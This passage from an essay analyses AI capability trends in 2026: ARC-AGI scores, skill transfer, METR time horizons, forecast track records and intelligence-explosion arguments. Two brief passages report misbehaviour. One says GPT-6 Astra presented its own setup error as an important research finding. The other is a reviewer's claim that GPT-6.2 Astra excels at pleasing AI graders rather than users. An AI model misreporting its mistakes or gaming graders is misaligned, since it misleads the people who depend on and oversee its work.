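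A smaller system shows how a model can learn like this without any change to its weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests its guesses about a game with a few moves at a time. It keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out, and the scripts it can reuse. The system scored about 76% on the test games, although Frieder had not trained the model on any of them.

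### Slow training and quick learning

Astra's few moves and AlphaStar's 60,000 years are compatible, because they measure different kinds of learning. Training a language model still takes far more language than a child hears. A common estimate is that a child has heard at most about 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, roughly 100,000 times as much. Under Chollet's definition, which counts prior knowledge against a system, all this training data makes the model's quick learning afterward much less impressive.

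The amount of initial training matters less to someone who wants to know what AI will be able to do, because a developer does that training once and the model can then use what it learned on each new task. AlphaStar's years of practice were useful only for StarCraft, so that kind of system compared least favorably with human learning.

Quick learning also has limits that the ARC games, with their fixed rules and definite goals, hardly test. ARC Prize itself describes the format as tightly bounded and does not call Astra an AGI. Hong and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch AI's charts and asked for a new one in the same style. The result was cluttered with information, while a human designer produced a clean and simple chart. Examples of good taste are harder to learn from than a game that reacts to every move, because they don't show which of the model's guesses were wrong.

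A model also keeps what it learns this way only as long as it keeps its notes. In a year on the job, an employee absorbs thousands of small lessons, many of them hard to put into words. A model can reread a file of instructions each morning, but that works only for lessons that somebody wrote down and that the model can find when it needs them. The essay's match of a hundred games against an opponent who adapts is therefore still a good test, and success at short games does not show how a model would do in it.

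### Strong models and ordinary work

Epoch AI's 2026 results count against the idea that intelligence spreads freely from subject to subject. If it did, a model that can settle a famous problem in mathematics should also be able to do an ordinary office job. In October, Hong and colleagues gave six models eleven tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The models did fairly well on clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, and worse on tasks that needed judgement. Epoch AI would have rejected each piece of work or sent it back for revision.

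GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models, and it set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A researcher with much less mathematical ability would probably have suspected a mistake in the set-up.

Newer models had still not closed the gap when Hong tested them in November, but the gap can close on some tasks. Epoch AI removed the task of making basic charts from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

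Software engineering on private code is another useful test, because the model can't have seen the code during training. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) used tasks from real companies, where a change might affect bills or taxes and has to follow the company's conventions. The best model, Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, though there were only ten tasks. The published figures don't include results for an engineer equally new to the code, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliarity.

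Skills also continue to vary within a single model. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test of eleven valuable fields, including chip design, law and biology, on which the best model at first scored 12%. Designers usually make new benchmarks hard for current models, so the low score is less informative than the differences between fields. Later in November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering.

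Some training may even improve one ability at the expense of another, as it did for the imitators in Huan's experiment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this has happened to GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he writes that it can solve extremely hard problems but often can't work out what the user wanted, a weakness he had thought was gone. He adds that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. If developers rely on automatic grading, they may train a model to satisfy graders instead of people. This is one reviewer's judgement, though it fits the weakening general factor that Krakauer found in models from late 2024 and 2025.

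Gains may be spreading between tasks even if models still do poorly at ordinary work. Office tasks combine many skills, and a model could improve at many of them for some time before it finished many whole tasks to an employee's standard, as with the task of ten correct steps.

### Size, methods and tools

The objection is about enlarging a system, but developers changed much more than size in 2026. The ARC results allow an unusually clear comparison because ARC Prize ran the same model in two ways. Under standard conditions, GPT-6 Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. OpenAI's set-up also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories so the model could keep using them.

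| Reasoning effort | Standard conditions | OpenAI's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At low effort, the change of set-up raised the score by 80.5 points. The weights were the same in both cases, so the gain did not come from a larger model. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, written for OpenAI, Bigio and Sanders recommend that testers use these settings because the company's own products do. They think the standard conditions hid an ability the model already had. ARC Prize will report both scores, but thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions too.

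Much smaller systems improved as well. ARC Prize reported that the first ARC-AGI-3 competition prize of 2026 went to a small open model that wrote and ran code to work out each game's rules. On the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the best competition score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Entrants have to run their systems on limited hardware, so they could not have achieved this just by using a giant model. Frieder credits his own results to many complementary design and training choices rather than any single one.

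The gap between GPT-5.5's 0.43% and Astra's 62.7% is harder to explain. The model itself changed, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research on initial training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not separate the contribution of size from the rest. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus sees the result as support for a different approach, the use of explicit symbols, which he has recommended for years. He welcomes the model's use of them to represent the games, but says nobody knows how robust this ability is. The model's use of symbols is also compatible with scaling, since there is no sign that anyone programmed it in.

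The frozen-skills essay unintentionally supports the view that methods matter. It cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that repeating developers' earlier scale-up of reinforcement learning would take a million data centres and five times the world's annual output of electricity. Nobody has built anything on that scale, but models have improved enormously since. If Ord's calculation was right, most of that improvement must have come from something other than another such scale-up.

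A defender of scaling can answer that the new methods are ways of using computing power. Reinforcement learning lets a model practise for longer, and tools let it try more ideas, which is what Sutton recommended. This is a good defence of the bitter lesson, but anyone who makes it concedes part of the abacus objection, because people had to find new ways to use the extra computing power, and more of the original training might not have been enough.

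Developers could separate the effect of size from that of training method with a fairly simple experiment. They would build the same design at several sizes, train every version on the same mathematics problems by the same method, and measure what fraction of the relative gain in mathematics also appeared in other subjects. If that fraction rose from a tenth in the smallest model to half in the largest, size would be making skills more general. If it stayed at a tenth, a larger model would be better at mathematics but no better at applying what it learned to other subjects.

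## What a forecast can extrapolate instead of intelligence

Companies and governments have to plan for AI before researchers agree on how far its skills transfer, so they rely on forecasts. One of the best known was published in 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a bright high-school pupil, and asked where the same progress would lead by the end of 2027.

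### School grades and powers of ten

Aschenbrenner measured the input as effective computing power, which includes the gains from better algorithms. He estimated that it grew by 4.5 to 6 powers of ten between GPT-2 and GPT-4. His best guess was that it would grow by about five more, or 100,000-fold, over the next four years, so he expected another jump as big as the one from preschool to high school. He thought this jump would probably produce a system that could do the work of an AI researcher.

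Computing power can be measured, so that part of the calculation can be checked. The rest assumes that each tenfold increase produces the same improvement, and we can't tell from school grade levels whether two improvements are equal. A nine-year-old whose arithmetic score matches the average fourteen-year-old's has usually done nine-year-olds' arithmetic very well, and may never have seen algebra. Grade levels also end with school. Thirteen years turn a four-year-old into a high-school pupil, and another thirteen turn that pupil into a thirty-year-old, who may be a surgeon or may have learned little since school.

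The deadline is still a year away. Of the predictions that can already be checked, those in ordinary units are the easiest to check. Aschenbrenner noted that if AI revenue kept doubling every six months, one large technology company would earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic reached that annual rate in July, but only when their revenues are combined. Aschenbrenner also correctly expected chatbots to become agents that operate a computer.

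His prediction that AI would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 is much harder to grade. It holds for mathematics, but no model that Hong tested on Epoch AI's own work met the standard for an employee. Whether the prediction is correct depends on which tasks are tested, so a forecaster might do better to start by specifying them.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

Instead of intelligence, a forecast can extrapolate the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes 50% of the time. The human time is a measure of the task's difficulty, not of how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

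METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Each model then attempts every task about six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

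ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, and *α* and *β* are constants fitted to that model. At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so *t* is 2^(*α*/*β*). With *α* = 4.2 and *β* = 0.6, the horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes, or just over two hours. The same model's 80% horizon is about 26 minutes, which is the more useful figure for a business that needs reliable work.

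Horizons have grown enormously:

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | About a working week |

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the last figure from METR's November update and gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. If that rate continued, the horizon would be about ten working weeks in late 2027 and two working years in late 2028.

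Estimates of recent horizons are also the least certain, because METR has few tasks long enough to test the best models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In January she had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, or a working week. By early March she thought that forecast was much too conservative.

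### How much depends on the choice of tasks

The estimated growth rate of horizons depends partly on which tasks METR includes. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). For models released since 2023, METR reports that this cut the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131, which raised the estimated annual growth from 4.6-fold to nearly sevenfold. The uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap, so some of the difference may be noise.

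An error that affects all the human times equally changes the length of the horizons but has little effect on their growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number leaves their growth rate unchanged. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of 2.3 times shifts the date of any milestone by about four months. The analysis could not rule out that METR had recruited better engineers for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time itself.

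Hours are a real amount, but multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Tasks that take several weeks may not follow the same pattern as shorter ones.

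This is a problem for anyone who treats the horizon as a measure of intelligence. A forecaster who only wants to know which software tasks AI will finish next year can still use it, if those tasks resemble METR's.

Most work is unlike METR's tasks, which are self-contained and can be scored by a computer. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. In some fields, the time a task takes a person hardly predicts whether an AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian note that an earlier study of video understanding found little relation between the two.

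The November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of them was to design new tests for AI. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

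Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He puts the trend's 80% horizon for 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its internal work. Much of the difference comes from comparing different models, but when Naam matches the models, the benchmark figure is still 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

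Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the requests at every length were impossible, even a perfect worker would have no 80% horizon. That could explain part of a 33-fold gap. But impossible tasks alone would not obviously explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies.

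### Indexes, single benchmarks and money

A capability index such as Epoch AI's covers many more subjects than a time horizon does, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that its units are harder to interpret. A forecaster who projects a score of 190 still has to work out what a model with that score could do.

Claims about the speed of progress on an index also depend on how its scale is spaced. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports an acceleration measured on Anthropic's own version of the index. If a point near the top of that scale represented only about half as much improvement as a point lower down, progress would not have accelerated.

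The score on a single benchmark is easier to understand, but it can't go above 100%. GPT-6 Astra has reached 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, so these tests can show little or no further improvement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years.

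Low scores also mislead by making progress look small. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Both roughly double the odds of success. A forecaster who sees only a gain of two percentage points will expect the next two years to be as uneventful as the last two.

Revenue and economic output have no ceiling, and they measure something people care about, but they also depend on prices, regulation and how quickly firms change their habits. In the large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Such machines could presumably do every job, yet the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Slow adoption may partly explain the 69-year gap, but Sarma and colleagues also report that wording alone can shift answers by ten to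 fifteen years.

They recommend that planners choose observable triggers for changing their plans, such as AI finishing weeks-long software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. A government can watch for either without deciding how intelligent the systems are.

### Forecasts that were too low and too high

Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more bullish than most, but some of his own forecasts were far too low:

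| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. The faster progress that began in 2024 continued, but he explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether it would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one.

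Forecasts were furthest off in research mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of them, Navier–Stokes. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights.

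This record is evidence against sceptics who expected progress to stall. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because forecasters mostly score questions with definite answers, and reinforcement learning has improved AI most where a computer can check the answer. Todd also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The lack of a large effect is consistent with AI that has uneven abilities, but also with general AI that firms have been slow to adopt.

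The result also depends on whose forecasts are scored. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. By August it had settled five, and only one was correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a claim that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. Five is a small sample, but it suggests how both complaints can be right. Forecasts of test scores were too low, while famous people promised too much about jobs and general ability.

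*AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario of rapid progress toward superintelligence, was between these extremes. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of its creators, found that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. But Todd puts Anthropic's earnings at an annual rate of about $65 billion, above the $38 billion that the scenario predicted for the largest AI company in September 2026.

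### More code and harder problems

Even a correct forecast of what AI can do may poorly predict the results of using it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work of a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, a release takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of the original time, so a team can make 30% more releases. Even instant coding would allow only 56% more. The real causes may be different, since some of the extra code may have been unnecessary.

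Mukunda makes a similar argument about science. The scientists at Los Alamos accounted for only about 4% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, and the plants that produced uranium and plutonium for 80%. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory, later testified that the bomb required scientists but that scientists alone could not have built it.

Mukunda also argues that further learning gets harder. People apply intelligence first where feedback is quick and clear, as in mathematics and coding. The problems that remain are ones like cancer, where experiments on living systems take years. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

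The rising difficulty of research is a better argument against extreme forecasts than the abacus objection, because it applies even to a fully general AI. But the chip industry kept doubling transistor density for decades by hiring more researchers as the work got harder. If AI can supply the extra research labour, progress could continue or even speed up, at least in fields where labour is the main constraint.

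### An explosion measured in research

Predictions of an intelligence explosion take this possibility to its limit. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could do the same. The definition doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence, because a machine that beats everyone at every activity ranks first however we weight the abilities.

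The philosopher David Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion argument needs a scale that measures amounts of intelligence. His "proportionality thesis" holds that increasing a system's intelligence by some amount increases the intelligence of the systems it can design by the same amount. If systems can only be ranked by intelligence, "the same amount" has no meaning.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, instead asks about the returns on reinvesting mental work in better minds. He introduces the idea with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. If *k* is below 1, the chain reaction dies out. The reactor's *k* was 1.0006, so the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. In a bomb, *k* is far above 1. Yudkowsky describes three corresponding futures for AI,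 in which self-improvement dies out, gradually speeds up the economy, or causes an intelligence explosion.

The comparison works for neutrons because they can be counted. Yudkowsky's case for a fizzle assumes that *w* units of mental work improve performance by log *w*. On that assumption, 1,000 units return 6.908 (using natural logarithms), and adding that to the original work raises the return only to 6.915. But we can add a return to the work only if both have the same units. If we scored performance so that 1,000 units of work returned 1,000, reinvesting that return would double the work. Both scales would rank systems in the same order, but we would predict a fizzle from one and an explosion from the other.

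We can avoid this by measuring research output. One suitable measure is the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed test score, which researchers reduce by finding better algorithms. Suppose AI does all of this research, and each halving of the cost lets a company run twice as much AI research labour. If the first halving takes a year, the time for later ones depends on how quickly the research gets harder:

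| Research needed for each halving, compared with the one before | Months for the first four halvings |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 |

Progress gets harder in every row of the table, as Mukunda expects, but in the first row it still speeds up. To rule out an explosion, he would have to show that the difficulty at least doubles each time. It rose much more slowly in his chip example. If density doubled about every two years, an 18-fold rise in research over four decades means that each doubling took only about 15% more research than the last. Difficulty may rise faster for algorithms than it did for chips, and the table leaves out experiments, which need computing power as well as labour.

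Researchers have begun to measure parts of this loop directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to speed up a program for training AI, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The result is in hours and requires no score for either model's intelligence. But it covers one task with an easily measured goal, and research also involves choosing what to work on.

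METR also studied Anthropic as a whole. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution and saw no strong diminishing returns. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well that evidence supports these conclusions.

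Even a confirmed explosion in research output could be narrow. An AI that could only make training cheaper would fit the first row of the table if that work sped up enough. To become Good's machine, it would also have to improve at intellectual activities unrelated to building AI.
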